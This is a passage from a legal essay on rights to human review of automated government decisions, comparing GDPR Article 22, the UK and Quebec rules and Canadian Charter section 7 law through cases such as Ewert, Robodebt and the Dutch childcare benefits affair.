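Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission's version would no longer treat Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments also resisted the change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a draft compromise from April, explains that the draft kept the prohibition but clarified that, under the exception for contracts, an automated decision could be "necessary" even if a person could have made it instead.

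That clarification would matter considerably to borrowers. A bank can almost always have a person assess a loan, so the contract exception would rarely apply on a strict reading, but it might apply to most online lending on the April reading. The clarification would matter much less to someone claiming a benefit, because the agency would rely on a statute.

The governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February, after which the two can negotiate. Until they finish, Article 22 and the rulings on it remain in force.

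The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since gone further than the Council's draft. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now generally let software make significant decisions alone, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

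A British applicant who complains about an automated refusal has much the same rights as before, so the change mostly affects people who don't complain. Under the old rule, an organisation had to meet one of the three exceptions before it could automate their cases. Now it usually only has to provide the safeguards.

The British Act improves the definition by treating a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", so a person's signature alone should not count as such involvement. But ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, and a future government could set a low standard.

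### Quebec's lower threshold

Quebec comes closest to a right that applies whatever the stakes. Its public-sector privacy law covers any decision that a public body bases exclusively on automated processing of personal information, even if the decision does not significantly affect the person. The law gives someone denied a parking permit this way the same rights as someone denied a disability pension.

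Besides giving reasons and access to a staff member on request, the public body must tell the person that the decision was automated, no later than when it announces the decision. If the person asks, it must also identify the personal information it used and explain the right to have that information corrected.

The notice may be the most valuable of these, because people can't use the others if they don't know that software decided their case. Quebec does not prohibit automated decisions or require an exception for them, so regulators have less to enforce than under Article 22. The staff member must be able to review the decision, but the law sets no standard for how thorough the review must be.

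### A refusal that an official approved

Suppose the woman with multiple sclerosis applies for her disability benefit again. The software scores her 91 for fraud because of her brother's deposits and recommends refusal. An officer who sees little except the score clicks "approve" to accept the recommendation.

In Quebec, the agency would argue that the decision was not exclusively automated because its officer made it. She could answer that, under the law, what matters is the basis for the decision rather than who approved it, and that the officer had considered only the software's output. This is a reasonable argument, but she would have to make it without knowing what the officer had read. If she lost, Quebec's administrative justice law would still require the agency to give reasons for refusing her and to make sure, before refusing, that her file contained all the useful information.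 This last duty, which is not specific to AI, might well get the loan from her brother onto the record.

She would have a better case under Article 22. The refusal significantly affects her, and SCHUFA supports treating a score as the decision if officers nearly always follow it. European data protection authorities likewise said in 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role with no real influence on the result.

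The agency could reply that SCHUFA involved two companies, neither of which could have given the borrower a full explanation, whereas here one agency holds both the score and the file. But the court also worried that organisations would evade Article 22 by calling a decisive score mere preparation, and a single agency can do that just as easily. The most useful evidence would be how often officers reject the software's recommendations. If they accept 98 of every 100 recommended refusals, she should probably win, unless the software is so accurate that a careful officer would also have accepted 98.

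If Article 22 did apply, the agency would need a statute that authorised the automated decision and gave her a way to reach a human. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, she could learn which deposits had raised her score, and perhaps whether she would have passed without them. Once the delayed parts of the AI Act apply, Article 86 should entitle her to an explanation without her having to argue about the officer's role.

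| Rule | Must the loss be serious? | Does the officer's approval defeat her claim? | What she could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Probably not, if officers nearly always follow the score | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest the refusal |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, and in a listed field | No | An explanation |
| UK rules since February 2026 | Yes | Not if the officer's involvement wasn't meaningful | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest the refusal |
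| Quebec's privacy law | No | Probably, unless she shows that the officer relied only on the score | Notice, the data used, reasons and access to someone who can review the refusal |

### Thresholds and sliding scales

None of these rights applies to everyone. Article 22 requires a significant effect, so applying it still involves judging the stakes, and the AI Act relies partly on a list of fields that legislators considered risky. Quebec's right does not depend on how serious the decision is, but it covers only decisions that are exclusively automated.

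Like Article 22, the Canadian scale has a threshold and some kind of minimum. Section 7 and the duty of fairness each cover only certain interests, and *Harkat* set a minimum of disclosure. The two approaches differ in how much the protection grows past the threshold. Under Article 22 it hardly grows, while a Canadian court can go as far as requiring a lawyer at public expense and a hearing before a judge. This is a difference of degree, so a country could combine them, with a common minimum for everyone and more procedure for those who stand to lose more.

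Defenders of the common minimum reply that people can use a threshold much more easily than a scale. A refusal letter can state in one sentence that software made the decision and that the applicant can ask for a person to review it. A letter saying that the applicant is entitled to whatever procedure follows from five factors with no fixed weights would not be useful. Once an applicant has crossed the threshold, both the applicant and the clerk who answers the phone know that a person must review the decision on request.

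This is a strong argument for rights that people must claim themselves, though it makes the threshold sound simpler than it is. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to a regulator in October 2018 and did not learn until December 2023 that her score counted as a decision. Whether a decision is "solely" automated also depends on facts that the agency holds. Still, the SCHUFA ruling now helps anyone with a similar score, whereas a ruling on the Baker factors depends more on the circumstances of the person who sued. Legislators could simplify the threshold by presuming that a decision is automated whenever software recommended the result, unless the agency can show that its officers regularly depart from the recommendations.

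A common minimum need not be expensive either, if people have to ask for a review. Suppose an agency automates 100,000 decisions a year and a proper review takes half an hour. Reviewing every decision would take 50,000 hours a year, which is the work of about 30 full-time officials. If 5% of applicants asked for a review, two officials could do the reviews in 2,500 hours.

The saving comes from people who don't ask for a review, and some of them will have lost the most. Someone who is seriously ill, or who can't read the letter, may lose an income without objecting. For losses that serious, the agency should have a person examine the case even if no one requests it, and it needs some kind of scale to decide which losses qualify. The common minimum therefore works better as a floor under the scale than as a replacement for it.

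### Discretion and human commitment

A right to human review lets software decide first. Sancho McCann's argument about discretion supports the stronger claim that software should not make some decisions at all. McCann describes discretion as a duty to consider the particular case in good faith, not a freedom to choose any result. The applicant has a right to that consideration, though not to a specific outcome. On this view, even if nobody could tell the software's decisions from those of good officials, it would still deny applicants the consideration they were owed.

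McCann also argues that legislatures often leave a law vague because they expect officials to work out what it should mean for the people in front of them, and to commit to the answer. With software, the designers settle what the law means in practice but never meet the applicants, while the officials who do meet them can treat the result as the computer's. McCann observes that "an algorithm does not cry; an algorithm does not die", and wants these decisions made by someone who can feel the stakes.

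The argument is most persuasive for decisions like the one in *Baker*, where an officer had to judge whether humanitarian and compassionate grounds justified an exception. More facts could not have settled how much hardship was enough. If the state separates a woman from her children based on such a judgment, it seems right that a person should make it and answer for it.

The argument is much less persuasive for questions that have a correct answer. The woman with the fraud score needs someone or something to establish that her brother was repaying a loan, and she would reasonably prefer accurate software to a committed officer who gets it wrong. Refugee claims are harder to classify. Their central question, whether the claimant would face persecution, is largely factual, and a mistake could be fatal. If software were clearly more accurate, insisting on a human could send people back to danger.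 Defenders can reply that nobody can show that software is more accurate, because governments seldom learn what happened to the people they returned.

McCann would still let officials use software as a tool. In McCann's example, an animal shelter's software recommends whether to approve, reject or examine an application to adopt a dog. An employee looks at the parts of the form that the software has highlighted, checks the rest for anything that points the other way, and follows the recommendation. McCann considers this a genuine exercise of discretion.

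That seems a fairly low standard for decisions more serious than a dog's adoption. An officer could review a benefit file the same way in a minute or two and never discover that a deposit was a loan repayment. So a law that allowed only a human officer to refuse a benefit claim would achieve little unless it also specified what the officer had to read and whom they had to ask.

### Refugee decisions and proposed bans

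The best-known Canadian case for caution about automating refugee decisions is *Bots at the Gate* (2018), by Petra Molnar and Lex Gill, published by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and International Human Rights Program. Molnar and Gill argued that automated systems could miss the nuance and complexity of many immigration and refugee claims, and that the people affected had little power to defend their rights. They also warned that officials might defer to a system because they assumed technology was scientific and fair.

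They wanted the government to freeze new systems until it had binding standards, rather than ban them permanently. They also wanted it to develop a public method for deciding which kinds of decision were unsuitable for automation. The Directive, which took effect the following year, partly supplied such standards.

The point about nuance is somewhat weaker than it was in 2018, because current language models handle long, unusual stories far better than systems did then. The point about deference is no weaker, and it may become stronger as the software improves, because officials will have better reasons to trust the software and fewer chances to practise disagreeing with it.

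In the fourth review of the Directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed a list of unacceptable uses of AI for an appendix to a separate directive on government services and technology. The examples include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that limit their place in society, guessing ethnicity from hair and eye colour, and building facial recognition databases with images scraped from the internet. Most of these would be just as objectionable if an official approved every result, so the list is not really meant to reserve decisions for people. It does not mention refugee claims, detention or benefits.

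Even some of the proposed bans require the government to weigh interests. Departments could use live facial recognition in public places in limited cases where the benefit outweighed the risk of harm, and a general principle would prohibit AI that poses "undue" risks. Someone would have to decide which risks are undue, presumably based on what people stand to lose.

The example closest to a reserved decision is a ban on police action against someone "based only on" an AI prediction that they will commit a crime. "Only" creates the same problem as "exclusively" in Quebec, since an officer could add a weak second reason and go ahead. The AI Act's ban on a similar practice, which has applied since February 2025, is worded more carefully. It exempts software that supports a human assessment if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. A Canadian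 rule on benefits could likewise require an officer to have evidence of undeclared income apart from the score. To get that evidence, the officer would probably have to ask the woman about the deposits.

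## The case for overseeing the whole system instead of the single case

An officer who asked the woman about her deposits would probably learn that her brother was repaying a loan, and would approve her benefit. But that would correct only her file, and the software would keep flagging other people whose relatives repay them. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) considers the usual reasons for giving people a human decision-maker, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has failed on all of them.

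### Twenty thousand mistakes or fifty

Suppose an agency's software makes a million benefit decisions a year, and 2% of them are wrongful refusals. Suppose a prison service also makes 500 custody decisions with a scoring tool, and 10% of them put prisoners in stricter custody than they need. Every prisoner gets a hearing, and the hearings catch four in five of the mistakes. The benefit applicants get a letter saying they can ask for a review, and 5% of those wrongly refused ask for one.

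| | Benefit decisions | Custody decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| People wronged | 20,000 | 50 |
| Mistakes corrected | 1,000 at most | 40 |
| Mistakes left | At least 19,000 | 10 |

A scale based on severity protects the prisoners well but misses most of the applicants, because they each lost too little to get an automatic hearing and did not ask for a review. Losing your liberty is worse than losing a benefit, but a wrong custody decision would have to be 400 times as bad as a wrongful refusal for the 50 prisoners to have lost as much in total as the 20,000 applicants.

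If twice as many people asked for a review, up to 1,000 more would get their money. If an engineer found the flaw behind half of the wrongful refusals, 10,000 would, including people who never opened the letter. The agency could start by having staff redo 1,000 randomly chosen files. They would expect to find about 20 wrongful refusals, which would put the true rate between about 1% and 3%.

Sampling works much less well for the prison. If 60 of its 500 decisions concerned Indigenous women, a 10% error rate would mean about six mistakes, and chance alone could easily produce three or nine. With so few files, the prison would do better to check every one.

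### Mathews v. Eldridge

American courts already consider the risk of error when they decide how much procedure someone is owed. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge had lost his federal disability payments after a state agency decided from his questionnaire and medical reports that he was no longer disabled. He could reply in writing and have a full hearing later, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped. The US Supreme Court had given welfare recipients that right in 1970.

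The court weighed three things: the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure (together with the probable value of any extra safeguard), and the government's interest, including the cost. Roughly, an extra safeguard is worth having if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds what it costs. Eldridge lost. Disability payments did not depend on financial need, so the court expected losing them to hurt less than losing welfare. It also thought medical reports were fairly reliable on paper, and that giving everyone an earlier hearing would be expensive.

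The *Baker* factors, like the *Mathews* test, include the importance of the decision, but they don't include how often the agency is wrong or how many mistakes another step would prevent. Canadian judges consider those questions indirectly, as in *Singh*, where they required an oral hearing because written documents are a poor way to judge credibility. *Baker* also protects legitimate expectations, which *Mathews* leaves out. The government's costs are an explicit factor in *Mathews*, whereas under *Baker* judges mostly account for them by respecting the agency's choice of procedure.

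The American test suits automated decisions better in one respect, because it gives a judge a reason to ask for the software's error rate. The court also said it was judging the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", which suits a system that handles a million files. But error rates are easy to present selectively. In *Mathews*, the reversal rates for officials' decisions ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions the parties counted. The benefits agency could truthfully say that reviewers had overturned only 0.1% of its decisions.

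Citron, an American law professor who has proposed a "technological due process", identifies a more basic problem. Finding out how a computer system reaches its results has a high fixed cost, while the benefit grows with every mistake the agency can then correct, and the *Mathews* test is bad at comparing the two. Suppose it would cost $2 million to find out why the software wrongly refuses people. That is far too much to spend over one woman's $1,400 a month, but for 20,000 people it comes to $100 each. A judge could count all of them under *Mathews*, but someone suing alone will rarely have evidence about anyone else's file.

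A flexible test also does not guarantee that agencies keep their procedures up to date. Parkin points out in *Adaptable Due Process* that many of the safeguards American agencies adopted after these rulings stayed virtually identical for over thirty years, while the welfare programs changed a great deal.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

The American scholar Jerry Mashaw objects that *Mathews* treats accuracy as the only purpose of procedure. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) looks for other purposes that might justify a general right to a human decision, but finds none that does.

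On accuracy, Huq argues that American law guarantees a process that keeps mistakes acceptably rare across all cases, not a correct decision in each one. Where there is plenty of past data, machines often predict better than people. In 2018, for example, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgment, which had a far lower success rate.

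Huq also doubts that taking part in a decision has enough value in itself to require a human decision-maker. Even in criminal trials, most defendants take part through a lawyer, and those who represent themselves must follow strict rules. Huq does not think individual complaints are a good defence against officials who trust software too much, either. The people affected may be "too erratic and uncertain a safeguard", and frequent audits might do better.

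Huq suggests instead that people should have a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if its predictions match what happens, so that about 20% of the people given a 20% risk of reoffending do reoffend. Huq uses the term more broadly to include sound training data, common industry standards, and respect for privacy and equality. Huq also says machines should not decide where there is too little data, no measurable outcome to predict, or a moral judgment to make.

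That would leave the humanitarian question in *Baker* to a person, but only because machines could not make moral judgments. Huq's reason might no longer hold if software improves, and language models already produce much more plausible moral reasoning than the prediction tools Huq had in mind in 2020. Better software would not affect Sancho McCann's reason, which is that the applicant is owed a person's commitment.

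Huq's argument is more convincing on equality. Studies of bail tools show that the common measures of false positives (people wrongly rated as dangerous) cannot all be equal across racial groups at once, so someone has to choose which measure matters most. A judge reviewing one defendant's score is badly placed to make that choice and may not notice that the tool's designers have already made it.

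Huq's companion article, *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State*, adds that individual lawsuits are a poor way to enforce rights that depend on how a system is designed. It proposes regulating systems before launch and also using aggregate litigation, in which a court hears many people's claims together.

### Evidence and public approval before launch

Huq thinks a right to a human is the wrong remedy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. That conclusion depends on experiments with human reviewers. If it is right, an agency can more easily adopt a flawed tool by assuring the public that an official checks every result. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor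 can blame the official.

Green would replace this with institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could not adopt the tool without democratic approval.

The federal Directive requires much less than Green's proposal. A department does not have to show that its officers can spot a wrong score, and the public has no vote. Under Green's proposal, a department that planned to give an officer forty files a morning would first have to test that arrangement, perhaps by adding files with known mistakes and counting how many the officer caught. This test would be cheap and very useful, and the Treasury Board could require it now.

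Democratic approval would be harder to arrange. Few people will study a proposal to sort employment insurance files, and those who do may represent vendors or unions more than claimants. Legislators could not examine every tool, so they would need a way to choose the most important ones.

*Humans in the Loop* (2023) takes a similar view of oversight but leaves the reviewer a larger role. It criticises lawmakers for "carelessly placing a human in the loop" and urges them to regulate the person and the software as one system. For a benefits agency, that could mean rules on the officer's workload and training as well as on the model.

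### Records that let others review the system

An auditor can check only what somebody wrote down. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that accountability research has focused too much on explaining models, when many problems start elsewhere, such as in the purpose an agency chose for a model or the assumptions its staff made when using it. They describe "unwitting opacity", which arises when the people who build and run a system don't think to record the relevant facts.

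Cobbe and colleagues would have organisations keep records at every stage, from commissioning the software and choosing its training data to making individual decisions and following up their effects. The idea comes from English administrative law, which treats a decision as a process that starts well before an official signs anything. With these records, an outsider could review either one decision or the whole process. The records would go mainly to regulators, courts and other overseers, because Cobbe and colleagues see little reason why the public should have to evaluate the models used on them. They also warn against recording everything, because too much information can hide a problem just as too little can.

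*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) turns a similar idea into a proposal for American courts. US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, including 445 that the government considers high-impact. Caputo would require an agency to keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would describe the system's role and data, its error rates for different groups, how the agency monitors it, and how often human reviewers use their discretion. Courts would examine the dossier as part of the official record.

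The agency would also have duties when it made a material change to a model. If an update raised the refusal rate for disability benefits by more than a preset threshold, for example, the agency would by default have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its likely effects. This would close a gap, because an update can change who gets a benefit without anyone changing the written rules.

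Finally, Caputo proposes "deference to audit". If the agency kept its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification, a court would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. A challenger could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests missed. Caputo wants auditors inside the agency, external government auditors, and a central body for the systems with the greatest impact.

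A Canadian court should be cautious about that presumption. Under *Vavilov*, an official must justify a serious decision to the person it affects, and an audit report about a million other people does not do that. The presumption's reliability would also depend on the quality of the auditors' work. Even without the presumption, the dossier would be valuable because it would give the woman with the fraud score evidence about the system that she could never collect herself.

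Caputo would require a fuller dossier when the stakes are higher, so this proposal also has a sliding scale. When judging the stakes, an agency should consider how many people a system affects as well as how much each could lose. Otherwise, a tool that makes a million modest decisions might get less scrutiny than one that makes 500 serious ones.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

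Two governments have run benefits systems that failed tens or hundreds of thousands of people, even though each person could ask for a review of their own case. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. A student who earned everything in the summer and properly claimed benefits for the rest of the year could therefore appear to have hidden income. The agency told such people to prove they did not owe a debt.

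In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The claims averaged roughly A$4,000, which many severity scales would treat as moderate. But the average does not show how the claims affected each person. The royal commission that investigated the scheme heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

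Individual review helped some people but left the scheme running. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients were unlikely to hear of the ruling. When Madeleine Masterton went to court in 2019, the government reduced her debt to zero, and the court never ruled on the method. The government conceded the point only in a second test case that November, and a class action then won compensation for people who had never complained.

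Robodebt also shows that system-level oversight can miss even a simple, unlawful formula when the auditor depends on the agency for information. Australia's ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017 but did not stop it, and the royal commission found in 2023 that government departments had misled the ombudsman.

The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as having cheated on childcare benefits. One of the risk models it used to select claims for closer checks included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator. Parents who had made small mistakes, such as failing to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, often had to repay a whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned the following month. By 2025 the government had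 recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data, including records of 1.4 million people's dual nationality that it still held in 2018.

These parents could appeal to a court, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment. Judges reviewing individual cases therefore approved the harshest part of the system. An audit of the risk model alone might have caught the use of nationality, but it would have missed the repayment rule, which had nothing to do with software. That is a good reason to review the whole process, as Cobbe and colleagues propose.

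### Ewert v. Canada

The leading Canadian case on risk scores, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), began with one prisoner's complaint and took 18 years. Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy or the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

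He first complained in April 2000. The prison service acknowledged that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners and said it would get an outside opinion, but it never did. In 2005 it closed his grievance and told him it was reviewing its tools. The Federal Court dismissed his first case in 2007, partly because of that review, and the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in 2008. At his trial in 2015, there was still no evidence that the service had finished the research.

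The trial judge relied on the psychologist Stephen Hart, who testified that the tools were probably less reliable or valid to some degree for Indigenous people. Hart could not say whether the difference was tolerable or profound. The judge found that scores from some of the tools had counted in decisions about Ewert's security level, parole recommendation and temporary absences. He held that the prison service had breached both its governing statute and section 7. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed both findings because Ewert had not proved that the tools gave false results.

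All nine Supreme Court judges rejected the section 7 claim. The majority assumed, without deciding, that the decisions affected Ewert's liberty or security of the person. Ewert argued that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners was arbitrary and overbroad, so he had to show that this use had no rational connection to predicting their risk. A biased tool can still have some predictive value, and Hart's uncertainty about the size of the bias was not enough to prove that these tools had none. Ewert also proposed a new principle of fundamental justice, that the state must obey the law, but he gave no detailed argument that it met the test for new principles. His equality claim failed because the evidence did not show that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk.

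He won under section 24(1) of the *Corrections and Conditional Release Act*, which requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this only required good record-keeping, and two dissenting judges agreed. The other seven held that a risk score is information about an offender, so the service must take reasonable steps to check that its tools predict well. The service had known about the concern since 2000. It had stopped using some other tools for Indigenous prisoners after studying them, but it had done nothing to check these five. The statute also required it to respect cultural differences and respond to Indigenous prisoners' needs.

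The lack of research lost Ewert his section 7 claim but won him his statutory claim, because the prison service had the prisoners' records and could have done the research. The statutory rule is much fairer to someone challenging software, since a prisoner cannot run a validation study.

The ruling in *Ewert* leaves room for a different section 7 argument, though no Supreme Court ruling establishes it. Ewert himself relied on principles about the content of state action, not on the right to a fair procedure, so the court did not decide whether a prisoner who may lose a great deal of liberty is entitled to a tool validated for people like him. A prisoner could argue that the right to answer the case against him means little if nobody knows whether his score is meaningful.

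The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the prison service to keep using the five tools only if it researched how well they worked for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, the service might then have to change how it used them or stop. But the declaration set no deadline and put nobody in charge of checking. In 2022 the Auditor General of Canada found that the service was placing Indigenous and Black men in maximum security at about twice the rate of other offenders. The disparities that worried the court had not gone away, though the audit does not show that the five tools caused them. The service's main security questionnaire was not one of the five, and the groups may differ in other ways.

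### Combining the two kinds of oversight

The obvious objection to system oversight is that it does not restore anyone's liberty. The declaration Ewert won did not cancel any decision about him. If he wanted to change his security level, he had to seek judicial review of that decision. The same would be true of the prisoner whose score included another man's escape attempt, because an auditor might find that the tool predicts escapes very well while that prisoner remained in medium security.

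Huq illustrates the problem with a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. She got the mistake corrected only because one conscientious person looked into it. A right to a well-calibrated machine would help her if the checks were generally bad, but if they were right 98% of the time, the machine could be well calibrated and still leave her without housing.

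Section 7 also protects each person separately. Under *Charkaoui*, someone facing long detention is entitled to a decision based on the facts and law of their own case, so the state cannot justify the detention by citing a low error rate. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to system-wide regulation.

Individual reviews can also improve audits. An audit sample of 1,000 files might include only one or two loan repayments, but an officer who hears the woman's explanation learns what the model gets wrong. The agency should then have to search for other people whom the same mistake may have harmed, and reopen their cases without waiting for them to complain. Such a duty would have made it much harder for the Australian government to treat Carney's ruling as relevant to only one person.

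Audits can help individuals in return. If an agency had to disclose that its model performs badly for people with irregular deposits, the woman could use that finding in her appeal, and an officer would have a reason to take her explanation seriously. Parliament could support this by extending the accuracy duty in *Ewert* to benefits and immigration. A person could then win by showing that the agency had good reason to doubt its software and failed to check it, without proving how often the software was wrong. The remedy should include both an order to test the system and a new decision in that person's case, because Ewert spent 18 years winning a ruling and still had to start again to change anything about his own imprisonment.

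## Which decisions section 7 reaches

Jeffrey Ewert could at least argue that his risk scores affected his liberty. The woman who lost her disability benefit would first have to persuade a court that section 7 covers her loss. If it doesn't, the constitutional scale doesn't protect her, however bad the software was. She would have only the duty of fairness and whatever rights provincial statutes give her, and the legislature can cut back both.

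### Welfare, housing and disability

The leading case on welfare is *Gosselin v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2002). In the 1980s Quebec paid many welfare recipients under 30 about $170 a month, roughly a third of what older recipients got, unless they joined a work or training program. Louise Gosselin sued on behalf of about 75,000 of them. She argued, among other things, that section 7 required the province to pay people enough to live on.

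The Supreme Court rejected her section 7 claim by seven to two. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that courts had so far used section 7 to stop the state from depriving people of things, not to make it provide them. She left open whether the state might have a duty to provide in special circumstances. But she found that Gosselin's circumstances did not qualify, because the programs offered a way to get more money and Gosselin had little evidence of actual hardship. Justice Louise Arbour, dissenting, would have recognised a right to basic subsistence.

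Later courts have made little use of that opening. In *Wynberg v. Ontario* (2006), Ontario's Court of Appeal refused to make the province provide particular education services to every school-age autistic child. In 2014 the same court dismissed, before trial, a claim that governments had failed to deal with homelessness. Homeless people won in *Victoria (City) v. Adams* (2009), where British Columbia's Court of Appeal held that the city could not forbid them to put up overnight shelters in parks when it had too few shelter beds. They were asking the city not to interfere with them, which is much easier to fit within section 7 than asking for housing.

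The woman with the fraud score falls somewhere between Gosselin and the campers. She wants money from the state, but the legislature has already granted it to people in her position. Her lawyer would say that the province deprived her of it. The province could not simply answer that welfare is a privilege, because in *Singh* Justice Wilson rejected the distinction between rights and privileges and looked at what the decision would do to the person. She would still have to show that losing the benefit affects her security and not just her finances.

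Whether section 7 applies depends partly on the size of the loss. The Department of Justice Canada says that section 7 does not cover rules that reduce what someone can earn, but may cover the complete loss of a livelihood. The Supreme Court has only suggested the latter in passing. The woman has an arguable case if the $1,400 a month is all she has, but someone who loses a $60 supplement probably does not.

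She may have a stronger claim based on her illness than on her poverty. Security of the person covers state action likely to seriously impair someone's health, so it would help her case if the benefit paid for her multiple sclerosis drugs. The province could cite *Chaoulli v. Quebec* (2005), in which three judges wrote that the Charter contains no freestanding right to health care, but that any health care scheme a government sets up must comply with the Charter.

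### Stress and stigma

She might also rely on the distress of losing her income and being accused of fraud, but *Blencoe v. British Columbia (Human Rights Commission)* (2000) makes that argument difficult. Robin Blencoe, a former provincial cabinet minister, waited about 30 months for a hearing into complaints of sexual harassment, while the stigma and the cost harmed his health and finances. The majority accepted that section 7 can apply outside criminal law but held that it did not apply to him.

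Under *Blencoe*, the state must cause the psychological harm, and the harm must be serious. The majority had in mind interference with intimate choices, such as a parent's decision to raise a child. It doubted that such interference would include the "stress, anxiety and stigma that result from administrative or civil proceedings". A letter alleging benefit fraud causes that kind of stress. Courts also ask how the state's action would affect a person of reasonable sensibility, so an unusually severe reaction to the letter would add little to the recipient's claim.

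A scheme on the scale of Robodebt might be different, because recipients could rely on the right to life and try to show that wrongful debt notices made deaths more likely. They would need evidence about many people, since one death would not usually prove that the notices had raised the risk.

### Whether section 7 should cover economic security

Unlike the due process guarantees in the American Bill of Rights, section 7 does not mention property, as Sharpe and Roach point out in *Life, Liberty, and Security of the Person*. The US Supreme Court could therefore treat welfare as a kind of property when it gave recipients the right to a hearing before their payments stopped. A Canadian judge would have to find the same protection in the words "security of the person".

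Opponents say that the drafters left property out of section 7 on purpose, and judges should not bring it back under another name. It would also be hard to bring it back only for the poor. Sharpe and Roach observe that if security of the person included a right to own property or buy private health insurance, it could help the "haves" resist regulation and redistribution. A judge who raises welfare rates also does not have to decide which hospital gets less money, whereas legislators do, and voters can remove them if they choose badly.

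Supporters reply that the drafters omitted property because they did not want to protect wealth, which is a different matter from food and rent. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Irwin Toy* (1989), a case about advertising to children, when it declined to rule out economic rights on which a person's survival depends. Supporters can also point to *G. (J.)*, where losing custody of a child affected the parent's security, and fairly ask why losing one's only means of buying food should not do the same.

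A narrower rule would suit automated decisions better than a general right to subsistence. A court could leave benefit levels to the legislature and hold only that the state must follow a fair procedure before it stops the last-resort income of someone who still qualifies. But once a benefit cut counts as a deprivation, recipients could also challenge the eligibility rules as arbitrary or grossly disproportionate. A court could limit such challenges by protecting only benefits for which the person qualifies under the existing rules, which would help the woman with the fraud score but not Gosselin.

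### Immigration status

The law on immigration status is more confused. In *Chiarelli v. Canada* (1992), the government wanted to deport a permanent resident who had come to Canada at 15 and committed a serious crime. The Supreme Court did not decide whether deportation engages section 7 by affecting one of the three protected interests. It held that the process was fair either way, because non-citizens have no unqualified right to stay.

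The Court went further in *Medovarski v. Canada* (2005), holding that "the deportation of a non-citizen in itself cannot implicate" liberty or security. It gave little explanation. Two years later, in *Charkaoui*, it added that detention or the prospect of torture could still engage section 7.

The remaining question was when section 7 is engaged. In *Febles v. Canada* (2014), the Court upheld a rule denying refugee protection to people who had committed serious crimes, noting that Febles could still ask for a stay of removal if he faced death or torture. *B010 v. Canada* (2015) concerned Tamil asylum seekers who had arrived on a cargo ship and whom the government accused of people smuggling. They won on the meaning of the statute, but the Court remarked that section 7 is typically engaged later, when an officer assesses the risks of removal.

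In *Revisiting the Application of Section 7 of the Charter in Immigration* (2017), the law professor Gerald Heckman argues that courts apply section 7 too late in immigration cases. He compares the immigration system to a railway on which some lines end in removal. Each early decision is a switch that could send the person onto another line, and a decision that closes off that line makes removal more likely. In extradition and criminal cases, courts apply section 7 well before anyone loses their liberty, and Heckman finds no good reason to treat immigration differently.

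### The 2023 ruling and the Slepcsik appeal

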